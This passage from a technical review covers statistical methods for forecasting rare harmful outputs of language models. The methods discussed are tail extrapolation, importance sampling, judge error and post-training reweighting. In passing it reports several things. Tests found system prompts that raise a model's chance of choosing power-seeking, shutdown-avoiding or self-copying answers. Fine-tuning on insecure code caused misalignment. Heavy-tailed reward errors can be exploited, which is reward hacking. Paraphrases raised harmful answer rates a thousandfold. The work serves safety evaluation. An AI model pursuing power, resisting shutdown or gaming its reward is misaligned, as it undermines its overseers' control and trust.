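The log-normal method did far worse on behavior frequency than on worst-query risk. When the line is shallow, a modest error in the height of the tail causes a huge error in the number of queries needed to reach a threshold. The method's log error in forecasting dangerous information also rose with more data, from 3.3 at 100 queries to 4.0 at 1,000.

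Averaging the forecasts from many random evaluation sets (on a log scale) cut the Gumbel-tail error for dangerous information from 0.80 to 0.38, but the log-normal error only from 3.7 to 3.5. About half of the Gumbel-tail error therefore came from chance differences between evaluation sets, while nearly all of the log-normal error was systematic. A developer with only one evaluation set can't use averaging to reduce the chance error.

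### Measuring harm by sampling

A smaller experiment came closer to measuring real harm. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 outputs per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. They used 10,000 queries and excluded substances for which any of an initial 100 queries had an elicitation probability of 0.5 or more.

The Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk had an average log error of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the deployment maximum would equal the evaluation maximum. When the evaluation maximum was below 0.5 and the deployment maximum was above 0.5, the forecast correctly exceeded 0.5 three-quarters of the time.

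The error of 0.17 isn't comparable to the 1.7 for fixed sentences, because many of the highest probabilities here were large. If both the forecast and the true value are between 0.1 and 1, the log error can't exceed 1. The largest deployment set was also only 10,000 queries.

This approach needs enough outputs to measure the ten highest probabilities. When fewer than ten queries for a substance gave any harmful output in 100 samples, the researchers took 500 samples per query. They suggest saving effort by stopping early on queries unlikely to be among the ten highest, or by estimating the probabilities with importance sampling.

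### Tests on misaligned actions

The researchers also tested whether a developer's standing instructions to a model, called a system prompt, might make it choose a misaligned action. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in 21 fields, such as sales and medicine. It also wrote 107 questions about an AI seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, each with two possible answers, one of them misaligned. The researchers held the question fixed and forecast the highest probability of the misaligned answer across many system prompts.

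The average absolute error was 0.05 for the Gumbel-tail method and 0.12 for the log-normal method. These averages include many easy cases, in which some system prompt in the evaluation set had already made the misaligned answer more likely than not. Without those cases, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, so the Gumbel-tail method's advantage was smaller where a forecast is most useful.

The Gumbel-tail method's advantage largely disappeared when the researchers combined ten questions into a single measure of misalignment. Its absolute error was 0.07, compared with 0.06 for the log-normal method, though its log error was still lower (0.10 compared with 0.14). Jones and colleagues caution that answers to short multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model would do in a more open-ended task.

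Finally, they used the forecasts to predict which of two models would find the worse query for the same money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote better attack queries, but in the simulated budgets each cost 10 to 100 times as much as one from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The forecast chose correctly in 63% of 223 cases, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, it was right 79% of the time.

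### High and low forecasts

In the tests on dangerous information, the Gumbel-tail forecast of worst-query risk was too low 34% of the time and the log-normal forecast 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues consider 50% ideal, but a perfect Gumbel-tail forecast would be too low about 63% of the time. This is because it predicts the level that one query in n exceeds, and the highest of n random queries exceeds that level with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n. The method's bias toward high forecasts is therefore stronger than it appears when 34% is compared with 50%.

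Schwarzer and Niekum explain part of this bias. The method places the highest of 1,000 scores at a rarity of one in 1,001. The true rarity varies between samples, with a log-scale average of about one in 1,780. The method therefore treats the highest scores as more common than they usually are, which makes the forecast scores rise too quickly with n. With ten points and the formula i/(m + 1), the bias is upward for any ratio of deployment size to test size.

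The method can also forecast too low. Schwarzer and Niekum applied it to real user prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes, by factors of 5 to 246 at the worst size for each model. They used only 44 prompts per test, so the ten highest scores were nearly a quarter of the data. This was a harder test than any that Jones and colleagues ran.

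### How far the tests reach

Jones and colleagues report no results for base models alone. They pooled the two base models with the two post-trained ones in the main test of worst-query risk, and they used only post-trained models in the tests of misaligned actions and of sampled outputs. The method could be much more or much less accurate on base models than the average across all four.

The deployments in these experiments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluation sets. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would mean extending the line across six orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at larger scales, but checking this would require measuring millions or billions of queries.

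The evaluation and deployment queries also came from the same source, but real users change what they ask as a model improves, and attackers adapt to its defenses. The researchers suggest taking test queries from past use or a small trial release, and updating the forecast during deployment. Neither would provide data on a kind of attack that nobody has tried.

### Forecasting unseen queries without fitting a tail

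Angell and colleagues forecast the risk from unseen queries without assuming a shape for the tail. They asked Grok-3 to write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, then used importance sampling to estimate the elicitation probability of each of the 7,725 paraphrases. The elicitation probability is the probability of any answer that the judge considers harmful, not just one fixed sentence.

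When researchers sampled 100 answers to each of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests. That share rose to 61% when they used the most dangerous paraphrase of each request. A single wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk from a request that people may phrase in many ways.

For the forecast, Angell and colleagues randomly assigned 30% of the paraphrases to an evaluation set and 70% to a deployment set. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

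1 − F(τ)^n.

For example, if 3 of 2,318 evaluation queries exceed the threshold, there is a 73% chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries will too. The forecasts closely matched the results on the deployment set across a range of thresholds.

This test was easier than forecasting risk from entirely new requests. The queries were split at random, so the evaluation set contained an average of seven or eight paraphrases of each request, and most of the "unseen" queries were new wordings of those same requests. Keeping all the paraphrases of a request on the same side of the split would have made the test harder.

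The formula also can't forecast anything worse than the evaluation set contains. If no evaluation query exceeds the threshold, F(τ) is 1 and the forecast is zero for any number of new queries. The Gumbel-tail method can give a positive forecast in that case, but only by assuming that the line continues beyond the evaluation data.

### Searching for rarer queries

RareTrap, the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, searches for rare queries instead of extrapolating to them. It doesn't need access to the tested model's internals, but it needs a distribution of prompts that it can explore in small steps. To create one, it draws 200 random numbers and uses the token embeddings of a small open model to turn them into a 40-token prompt. Changing the numbers slightly gives a related prompt.

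RareTrap then applies multilevel splitting. It tests 1,000 prompts and keeps the 10% with the most severe responses. It makes small random changes to these to generate 900 new prompts, accepting only those whose responses are at least as severe as the cut-off. It repeats this with higher cut-offs until it reaches the target behavior.

One experiment estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would produce a response of at least 20,000 tokens. The cut-off for the top tenth was 878 tokens in the first round, 1,719 in the second and 8,118 in the third. In the last group, 33.5% of responses reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 0.0003. The experiment took 3,700 evaluations. That many random prompts would have produced about one response of this length on average.

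The researchers used RareTrap to estimate how often 12 models produced extremely long responses, and also tested 10 of them for extreme repetition. They used greedy decoding for the 10 open-weight models, so those estimates measure the rarity of the prompts, not the outputs. With prompts from the same small model, the estimated probability of an extremely long response ranged from 0.0013 for one open-weight model to 1 for another.

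How RareTrap generated the prompts could matter just as much. NVIDIA-Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, for example, produced extremely long responses to 55% of prompts based on its own embeddings but to 0.9% of prompts based on another model's. The prompts are artificial strings of tokens, and the researchers say the estimates do not predict how often the behavior would occur in real use.

In four comparisons with plain sampling, RareTrap's average estimates fell within the 95% confidence intervals. The researchers claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in those comparisons, because they had no independent check on rarer events. To apply the method to harmful answers, a developer would need a judge that gives graded scores.

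## What can make a tail estimate wrong?

A tail estimate depends on the judge, the queries, the prompt format and the sampling settings as well as on the model. An error in any of them can be much larger than the probability being estimated. Errors that affect a base model and its post-trained version differently also distort any forecast from one to the other.

### Judge errors can swamp rare harm

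Suppose one output in 100,000 is harmful and the judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000. In a million outputs, the judge will flag about 1,000 harmless ones, while only about 10 are actually harmful. If it also catches all 10, the measured rate is about 0.00101, or about 101 times the true rate.

Let θ be the true rate of harm, r the share of harmful outputs that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. Then

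measured rate = rθ + f(1 − θ).

A judge that misses a tenth of the harm makes the first term 10% too small, however rare the harm is. But the second term stays close to f as θ shrinks, so false positives eventually make up most of the estimate. If θ and f are both 0.1%, about half of the flagged items are false positives. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Pinterest, where a language model judges how much of what users see breaks the rules. The team therefore tunes the judge's instructions mainly to reduce false positives.

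False positives distort the estimate less for a base model, because more of its outputs are harmful. Suppose 1% of a base model's outputs are harmful and post-training cuts this to 0.001%. The judge in the example would flag 1.1% of outputs before post-training and 0.101% after it. Harm would seem to have become 11 times rarer, when it had actually become 1,000 times rarer. If several assistants were ranked by their measured rates of harm, the ranking would mostly reflect how often the judge wrongly flags their harmless outputs.

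However, f itself may be higher for base models, because their outputs can be very different from what the judge was designed to grade. For harmful requests, Angell and colleagues used a judge instructed to grade an interaction between a user and an AI model, but a base model may respond with a story, a forum thread or rambling text. For sycophancy and hallucination, they counted an output only if a judge also rated it at least 50 out of 100 for coherence. A similar check would help with base models.

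The judge's instructions also affect the estimate. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested 12 versions of the instructions with the same judge model, and the measured harmful rate of DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%.

### What reweighting and auditing can repair

Importance sampling does not remove the judge's false positives. With enough samples, it gives the probability that the model under test produces an output the judge flags, rightly or wrongly. With fewer samples, false positives can cause an occasional huge error instead of many small ones.

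Suppose half of a proposal model's outputs are harmful and half are refusals, while the model under test refuses almost every time. If the true probability of harm is 0.00001, each harmful output has a weight of about 0.00002 and each refusal a weight of about 2. A refusal wrongly flagged as harmful therefore counts as much as 100,000 harmful outputs. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal in 1,000, a run of 1,000 proposal outputs has a 61% chance of containing no false positives, in which case the estimate is about right. A single false positive raises the estimate to about 0.002, 200 times the true value.

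A person can correct most of this error by reading the flagged outputs with the largest weights. Dobi and colleagues similarly send the most influential flagged items to experts when their measured rate jumps. After plain sampling, a person would have to read all 1,010 flagged outputs to find the 10 harmful ones. Even then, the estimated rate would have a 95% interval from about 0.000005 to 0.000018.

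The alternative is to correct the measured rate with a formula:

θ = (measured rate − f) / (r − f).

Dobi and colleagues use this correction when f is no longer small compared with the measured rate. For very rare harm, it requires a very precise value of f. In the example, estimating θ to within 10% would require knowing f to within 0.1%, and people would have to check about a billion harmless outputs to get that precision. Auditing the flagged outputs takes far less work.

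Auditing flagged outputs cannot reveal harm that the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge of agents that handle customer transactions and found that it caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. On one test set, the judge flagged nothing. No formula can estimate the true rate from zero flags, so the paper calls for independent human labels.

A proposal model can make it practical to check unflagged outputs for harm the judge missed. With ordinary outputs from the model under test, a reader might go through more than 100,000 unflagged ones to find a single missed case. If half of the proposal model's outputs are harmful and the judge misses a fifth of those, about one unflagged output in six is harmful, so reading a few dozen would reveal that the judge is missing cases.

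### A different wording can change the risk a thousandfold

Angell and colleagues collected 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. The paraphrases were meant to resemble different users asking for the same thing, and were not jailbreaks. The table shows the estimated probability of a harmful answer for two of the requests, described only by topic.

| Topic | Model | Original wording | Most dangerous paraphrase |
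|---|---|---|---|
| Demeaning a person | Phi-4 | 5 × 10^−12 | 0.0015 |
| Demeaning a person | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10^−7 | 0.0014 |
| Demeaning a person | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 |
| Spreading prejudice | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10^−7 | 0.19 |
| Spreading prejudice | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10^−7 | 0.28 |
| Spreading prejudice | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0002 | 0.45 |

The smallest change is more than a thousandfold. The zero for Qwen2.5-7B means only that the sample contained no harmful answers, so the model might still give one.

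The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, but noise can't explain most of the effect. The earlier check with 100 ordinary outputs per request gave similar results for the other two models. With the most dangerous paraphrase, the share of requests with a harmful answer rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. However, some paraphrases softened the request. One, about disputing a card payment, left out the user's admission that they were trying to trick the shop.

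*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested seven models on harmful requests in 60 languages. For six of the models, paraphrases succeeded less often overall than the main wording. The average success rate across paraphrases can therefore fall while the worst paraphrase becomes much more dangerous.

### Base models have no standard prompt format

A base model has no chat format to separate a user's words from an assistant's. The tester has to choose another format, and that choice can determine whether the model answers, refuses or does neither.

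*Base LLMs refuse too* gave 100 harmful requests to three base models. They refused 48% of the requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. This goes against the common assumption that models learn to refuse only in post-training. When prompted in its chat version's format, the Gemma 2 9B base model mostly repeated the request or produced nonsense, so the researchers altered the format.

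In a follow-up test, the base model Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labeled the two speakers as user and assistant. The model refused all of them when the prompt also introduced a helpful and polite AI assistant. The researchers call many of these refusals incompetent because the model claimed it didn't understand or couldn't help. A harm estimate for the same model could therefore be high with one prompt format and close to zero with the other. But these are refusal rates under greedy decoding, so they don't show how much a tail estimate would change.

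*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cites a study by Sclar and colleagues in which small formatting changes moved LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The survey notes that the study tested capability, so a similar effect on safety scores is a reasonable concern but not established.

Tice and colleagues partly avoided the problem by including a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in the last stage of base-model training, which made the models familiar with the format of the safety test. They also averaged over eight prompt versions, which works well for estimating an average rate, but a tail estimate can still depend on a single version. If a query has an elicitation probability of 0.1 in one version and 0.00001 in the other seven, the mean is about 0.0125, nearly all of it from one version. Averaging on a log scale gives about 0.00003. A developer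 should choose between the two methods before seeing the results.

Researchers also have to separate the effect of the format from the effect of post-training. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) does this by testing the base model and its aligned version in both plain text and the chat format. If a base model produces much less harm in the chat format than in plain text, some of the apparent benefit of post-training comes from the format.

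### Sampling settings can create or delete a tail

Temperature changes the probabilities of rare outputs proportionally much more than those of common ones. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 99% and 1%, a temperature of 2 raises the unlikely one to about 9%. Software also often discards unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p.

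The order of these steps can also matter. If the software applies top-p with p = 0.95 before the temperature, it discards the 1% token, because the other token's probability already exceeds 95%. If it applies the temperature first, it keeps both tokens, and the unlikely one appears 9% of the time. If a harmful answer requires that token, the estimate for the same model is zero in one program and 9% in the other.

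Higher temperatures can make the output incoherent, so they do not always produce more harm. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested 13 post-trained models on math and multiple-choice questions. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six of them lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell because outputs ran on until they were cut off or never stated an answer, not because the models gave more wrong answers. Discarding unlikely tokens recovered most of the lost accuracy.

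Incoherent outputs may also make harmful behavior look rarer than it is. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sampled four models on 876 harmful requests and found the lowest rate of full compliance, 3.0%, at a temperature of 1.0. Larsen suggests that this may be because outputs were less coherent. Verdicts also became less consistent. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requests on which five samples did not all get the same verdict rose from 5.1% at a temperature of 0 to 23.6% at 1.0. Average compliance alone would have made the higher temperature look safer.

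The 5.1% should have been zero, because a temperature of 0 means greedy decoding. Larsen attributes the difference to hardware rounding and inconsistent verdicts from the judge.

At still higher temperatures, refusals can weaken. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) sampled models at a temperature of 2.0 on prompts they had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding. Between 0.72% and 1.40% of the samples were harmful. In one model, internal features associated with refusal were also active less often at the start of an answer at a temperature of 2.0 than at 1.0.

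All of these experiments used post-trained models, so the effects on a base model could be larger or smaller, and could differ from those on the assistant trained from it. La Rosa found that Llama-3.1-8B lost 38 points and Hermes-3-8B only 19, although the two share a base model. Using the same temperature before and after post-training therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

### Queries the test never included

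A tail estimate applies only to the kind of queries in the test. Angell and colleagues chose requests likely enough to elicit harm that they could check their method by ordinary sampling, so their results don't show how often harm would occur in everyday use. They suggest building a model of typical user requests to find out.

Some failures appear mainly in a narrow context. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code. The models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions more often when the questions resembled the training data, for example when they were formatted as a web application template. A general test set may contain no such questions.

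In long conversations, each query depends on the earlier answers. Angell and colleagues propose simulating the user's replies and multiplying the importance weights across turns. The estimate would also depend on how realistic the simulated user is, and the weights would vary more with every turn.

Agents can do harm through their actions even if their text is safe. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six models and found that they did not reliably make safe tool calls, the commands through which an agent acts, when their text was safe. The share of safe tool calls also varied greatly with whether the system prompt encouraged tool use or stressed safety, ranging from 16% to 73% for GPT-5.2 and from 74% to 95% for a Claude model.

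Coverage is harder to get right for a base model, because a new one has no users whose past queries could be used for testing. Its developer would have to use queries from an earlier assistant, whose users may have asked for different things. The developer could also search directly for bad queries, but Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find failures too rare to matter and still miss important ones if it covers the wrong kinds of queries.

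### Ten points support a long extrapolation

The Gumbel-tail forecast fits a line to the ten highest scores. Even if the tail is straight, the most efficient estimate of its slope from ten points has a standard error of about a third of the slope. In the earlier worked example, the forecast for the worst of a million queries was 0.054. If the score rises by a third more or a third less with each tenfold increase in queries, and the value at 1,000 queries stays fixed, the forecast ranges from 0.02 to 0.11.

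Fitting 40 points instead of ten would halve this error. But 40 of 1,000 queries is the top 4%, where the line may have a different slope than it does among the rarest queries. A developer can refit with different numbers of points and check whether the forecast changes. Jones and colleagues recommend testing the fit and adding uncertainty estimates, which their forecasts lacked.

The tests of the method are noisy too. With 100 evaluation queries, the method's average log error was 2.15 for deployments of 10,000 queries but 1.33 for deployments of 90,000, even though forecasting for the larger deployments should be harder. Each substance had at most 100,000 queries, enough for only one deployment set of 90,000, so the lower figure comes from few comparisons.

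Measuring elicitation probabilities by sampling biases the tail estimate upward, because the highest measurements are partly due to chance. Suppose 1,000 queries all have a true elicitation probability of 0.001, and we sample 100 outputs from each. There is a 99% chance that at least one query produces two or more harmful outputs, which gives a measured worst-query risk of at least 0.02, or at least 20 times the true value. Sampling the top queries again and using only the new outputs removes this bias. The problem is usually smaller for base models, whose harmful outputs are common enough to measure more precisely.

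A missing failure mode has the opposite effect and makes the forecast too low. Suppose one query in 10,000 belongs to a type that elicits harm half the time. A 1,000-query test has a 90% chance of including no queries of that type. A deployment of 100,000 queries will almost certainly include some, so its worst-query risk will be at least 0.5. The forecast in the worked example was 0.021, less than a twentieth of that, and the fitted line would show no sign of the error. Importance sampling has the same weakness when the proposal model never produces one kind of harmful answer. Missing failure modes may be especially likely with base models, since they can continue a text in many different voices and each voice could have its own failures.

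### A guaranteed lower bound

Nazeri and colleagues' algorithm calculates a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of harm for a single prompt, rather than an estimate with statistical uncertainty.

The algorithm searches the tree of possible outputs by repeatedly extending the most promising partial answer, based on its probability and on how closely the model's activations match a direction associated with harm. When the judge flags a partial answer, the algorithm adds that answer's probability to a running total and stops extending it. Because the flagged answers lie on separate branches, adding their probabilities counts nothing twice. The total leaves out any harm the search doesn't find, so after a poor search it is still a valid lower bound, but too low to be useful.

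The guarantee assumes that an answer remains harmful once the judge has flagged its beginning, and that the judge is correct. The first assumption always holds when the judge is a list of forbidden words, as it was in at least three of the four experiments. With another kind of judge, the full answer could turn out to be a warning or a refutation. If the judge flags harmless text, the bound can exceed the true probability of harm. The bound also applies only to the chosen temperature, maximum length and top-k setting.

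The table shows the highest lower bound for each of four requests when the search considered the ten most likely tokens at each step. The upper bounds come from ordinary sampling with the same budget of 1,000 tokens and hold with 95% confidence.

| Model and request | Temperature | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, request 1 | 1.0 | 2.3 × 10^−14 | 0.264 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, request 2 | 0.8 | 6.0 × 10^−7 | 0.049 |
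| Llama-3.2-3B, request 3 | 1.0 | 7.9 × 10^−10 | 0.092 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, request 4 | 0.4 | 1.3 × 10^−6 | 0.100 |

Even the narrowest of these ranges spans a factor of about 75,000. The upper bounds are high because 1,000 tokens are enough for only about a dozen to a hundred complete answers. A larger token budget would narrow the range from both sides, but the new algorithm improves only the lower bound. Researchers can use it to prove that a model sometimes produces harm, but they still need a large ordinary sample to show that harm is rare.

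Lower bounds are also a poor way to rank models, because a higher bound may only reflect a better search. For request 4, the bound fell from 1.3 × 10^−6 at a temperature of 0.4 to 5.4 × 10^−8 at 0.6, then rose to 9.2 × 10^−7 at 0.8. The true probability may not have followed the same pattern. A base model that spreads its harmful answers over many wordings could have a smaller bound than its post-trained version, even if the base model is much more likely to cause harm.

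## What does post-training do to a base model's rare outputs?

Post-training changes the probabilities of a base model's outputs, so even a perfect measurement of the base model's tail would not be enough to forecast rare behavior after post-training. One common form of reinforcement learning has an exact formula for its ideal result, in which each output's probability is multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward. Real training runs follow this formula only loosely, but we can use it to work out when a rare behavior should become common and when one model's worst query should stay worse than another's.

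### The reweighting formula

In reinforcement learning, developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by KL divergence. For a single query, let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model produces the output y, π(y) the probability that the trained model does, and r(y) the reward for y. Training then tries to maximize

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model is

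π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one.

To see why, solve this equation for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log Z + β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)). Substituting this into the objective makes the π₀ terms cancel and leaves

β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every model. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at π = π*. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses this identity and credits Korbak and colleagues with a fuller treatment. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with calculus.

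The formula is simplest in terms of odds, p/(1 − p). Suppose every output that shows a certain behavior earns one reward and every other output earns another. Z then cancels, and

odds after = odds before × exp(reward gap / β),

where the reward gap is the behavior's reward minus the reward for everything else. On a logarithmic scale, training adds the same amount to the odds whatever the starting probability was.

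*Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that as training raises a behavior's total probability, the KL divergence grows at a rate equal to the change in the behavior's log-odds since the start of training. Each further increase of the same size therefore adds more KL divergence than the last, and the best stopping point is where the KL penalty weight β times the change in log-odds equals the reward gap.

### When training rewards a rare behavior

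Suppose a behavior's reward gap is 12 times β. Its odds then grow by a factor of e^12, or about 163,000.

| Probability before training | Probability after training |
|---|---|
| 10^−3 | 99.4% |
| 10^−5 | 62% |
| 10^−7 | 1.6% |
| 10^−9 | 0.016% |

A behavior that starts at a probability of 10^−5 becomes the model's usual response, while one that starts at 10^−9 stays rare. A good tail estimate could distinguish the two beforehand, but an ordinary test could not, because even the more common behavior has a 99% chance of never appearing in 1,000 outputs.

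The forecast also depends heavily on the training settings. Halving β changes the factor from e^12 to e^24, which would raise even the behavior that starts at a probability of 10^−9 to 96%. Without knowing both the reward gap and how far training will go, a developer who knows the tail probabilities can predict which behaviors are more likely to emerge, but not whether any of them will.

### When training suppresses harm

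Safety training gives harmful outputs a lower reward. If the reward gap is −9.2β, the odds of harm fall 10,000-fold. But this calculation applies to each query separately, and training may not cover every query.

Two hypothetical base models, C and D, are tested on 1,000 queries. Model C has an elicitation probability of 0.01 on every query. Model D has a probability of 0.0001 on 999 queries and 0.5 on the last. Both models then go through training that divides this probability by 10,000 on all but one query, where it has no effect.

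| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate before training | 0.01 | 0.0006 |
| Worst-query risk before training | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Worst-query risk after training that misses Model D's worst query | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Worst-query risk after training that misses any other query | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

Model D's average rate is about 17 times lower than Model C's. If training misses Model D's worst query, Model D still ends up 50 times worse than Model C, as the tail estimate suggested. If training misses any other query, Model D ends up 100 times safer than Model C, and the tail estimate is misleading.

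If training misses one query at random, Model D will be safer 99.9% of the time, so the average rate is the better guide. If training misses half the queries at random, Model D's worst query is among them half the time. In practice, the misses are unlikely to be random. Developers usually aim safety training at the queries they know are dangerous, which makes a tail estimate based on those queries less useful. Training is more likely to miss a query nobody thought of, but the base-model test probably missed it too.

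Suppression can also be incomplete on a query that training does cover. Suppose the reward cuts the odds of 99.9% of the harmful outputs by a factor of e^12 but does not penalize the other 0.1%. The total probability of harm then falls only about 1,000-fold, and nearly all the remaining harm is of the unpenalized kind. To forecast the result, a developer would need to know how common that kind of harm was in the base model.

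### When a ranking survives

If training shifts the log-odds by the same amount on every query and in every model, the most dangerous queries stay the most dangerous. The models' ranking by worst-query risk also stays the same, because that risk is the probability for a single query.

Post-training can change which of two models has the higher average rate of a behavior. Suppose Model E has an elicitation probability of 10^−5 on every query, while Model F has 0.001 on one query in 50 and zero on the rest. Model F's average is twice as high. After training multiplies the odds by e^12, Model E shows the behavior 62% of the time on every query. Model F shows it 99.4% of the time on those few queries, for an average of 2%. Model F still has the higher maximum, but Model E now has the higher average. This reversal happens because probabilities can't exceed 1. It is not a concern when harm is rare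 and training makes it rarer, because the odds of a rare event are almost the same as its probability.

Real training shifts some queries more than others. Two queries change order when the difference between their shifts is larger than the original gap in their log-odds. If they start at 10^−5 and 10^−9, training has to favor the rarer behavior by a factor of 10,000 to reverse the order, but if they start at 1% and 2%, a factor of just over two is enough. Large gaps should therefore survive fairly uneven training, while small ones may not, as with the average rates in Tice and colleagues' experiments.

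### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula describes the best possible model, but a training run approaches it by sampling outputs and adjusting the model in response. If the model never produces an output during training, that output is never rewarded or penalized, so training doesn't correct it directly.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, samples several outputs for each query and compares each reward with the group's average. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if all the outputs fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that query. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 128 queries per training step and eight outputs per query. At that rate,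 a behavior with a probability of 10^−5 on every query would appear about once in 100 steps, and one with a probability of 10^−9 about once in a million steps. Training would almost certainly never reward the second behavior, however large the reward for it was.

Training can also lower the probability of outputs it never samples. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that when training makes sampled outputs more likely, the rest must lose probability because the total is always one. The gap between common and rare correct answers therefore widens, although the formula would raise both by the same factor. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) also finds that GRPO seldom reinforces low-probability correct solutions, and attributes this to the optimizer because the objective itself doesn't favor common solutions.

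Safety training also can't directly penalize a harmful output that it never samples, and its objective only weakly penalizes errors in the probabilities of rare outputs. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that a model's shortfall from the best possible score is β times its KL divergence from π*. Suppose a behavior should have a probability of 10^−5 but the trained model gives it 10^−3. If everything else is right, the shortfall is only about 0.004β, so a run can come very close to the best possible score while making a rare behavior 100 times too common.

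Many recipes leave out the penalty, as Yue and colleagues did in their comparison of algorithms, following two earlier projects. Without it, the best possible model produces only the outputs with the highest reward, however rare they were at the start. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure to settle on a few outcomes comes from maximizing average reward, and that the penalty merely opposes it. A weak penalty does little to counter this pressure. In the formula, a reward gap of 1 and a β of 0.001 give a factor of e^1000, enough to make almost any possible behavior near-certain. No real run gets close to that. With such settings, the result depends on what the model happens to sample and how long training lasts, and the formula gives little information about either.

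Training on one query also changes the model's behavior on others, because the same parameters produce all of its outputs. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) showed how far such effects can spread when they trained with random rewards unrelated to the outputs. According to the formula, this should change nothing, because every output has the same expected reward. But when they used 100 math prompts, the accuracy of a fine-tuned version of OLMo 3 on grade-school math fell from 86% to about 32%, while its scores for general knowledge and following instructions fell by only two or three points. When they used 10,000 varied prompts, all three scores collapsed.

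Training against common harmful outputs may also reduce rare ones that never came up during training. But training can spread bad behavior to unrelated queries, as Zhang and colleagues found in their fine-tuning experiments. The formula can't predict either effect because it treats each query separately.

### When the reward has rare, enormous errors

The formula also assumes that Z is finite. Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's outputs, and it can be infinite if the reward has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of a very high reward falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies this case, treating the measured reward as an output's true value plus an error.

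If the measured reward is heavy-tailed, some model provably earns an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model in KL divergence. The proof constructs such a model by making outputs with extremely high rewards slightly more common. Suppose the chance that a reward exceeds t is t^−3. A reward above 1,000 then has a probability of 10^−9. Raising that probability to 0.01 adds at least 10 to the average reward and produces a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. For rewards above a million, raising the probability from 10^−18 to 10^−5 adds just as much and produces a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the reward instead had a light tail, with a chance of e^−t of exceeding t, the same increase would require close to 10 nats no matter how high the threshold.

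In the heavy-tailed case, the trained model behaves almost exactly like the starting model, except that it occasionally produces an output with an enormous reward. If those rewards come from errors, the true value of its outputs is no higher on average than before. A KL penalty would not prevent this. If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value is unbounded, weakening the penalty raises the average true value without limit.

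In tests of two open-source reward models, the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A model that used the best sequence 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, with a KL divergence of 13 nats. The researchers did not search every possible sequence, and they think errors and true value are probably not independent in practice.

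Kwa and colleagues also note that a bounded reward prevents this failure. Math and coding runs often reward each answer with 1 or 0, so no single scoring error can be enormous. A wrong answer that the scorer marks correct can still earn the full reward, which is ordinary reward hacking. Whether or not the reward is bounded, the rarity of a bad output doesn't predict how much reward it will get.

### When a prompt can undo the suppression

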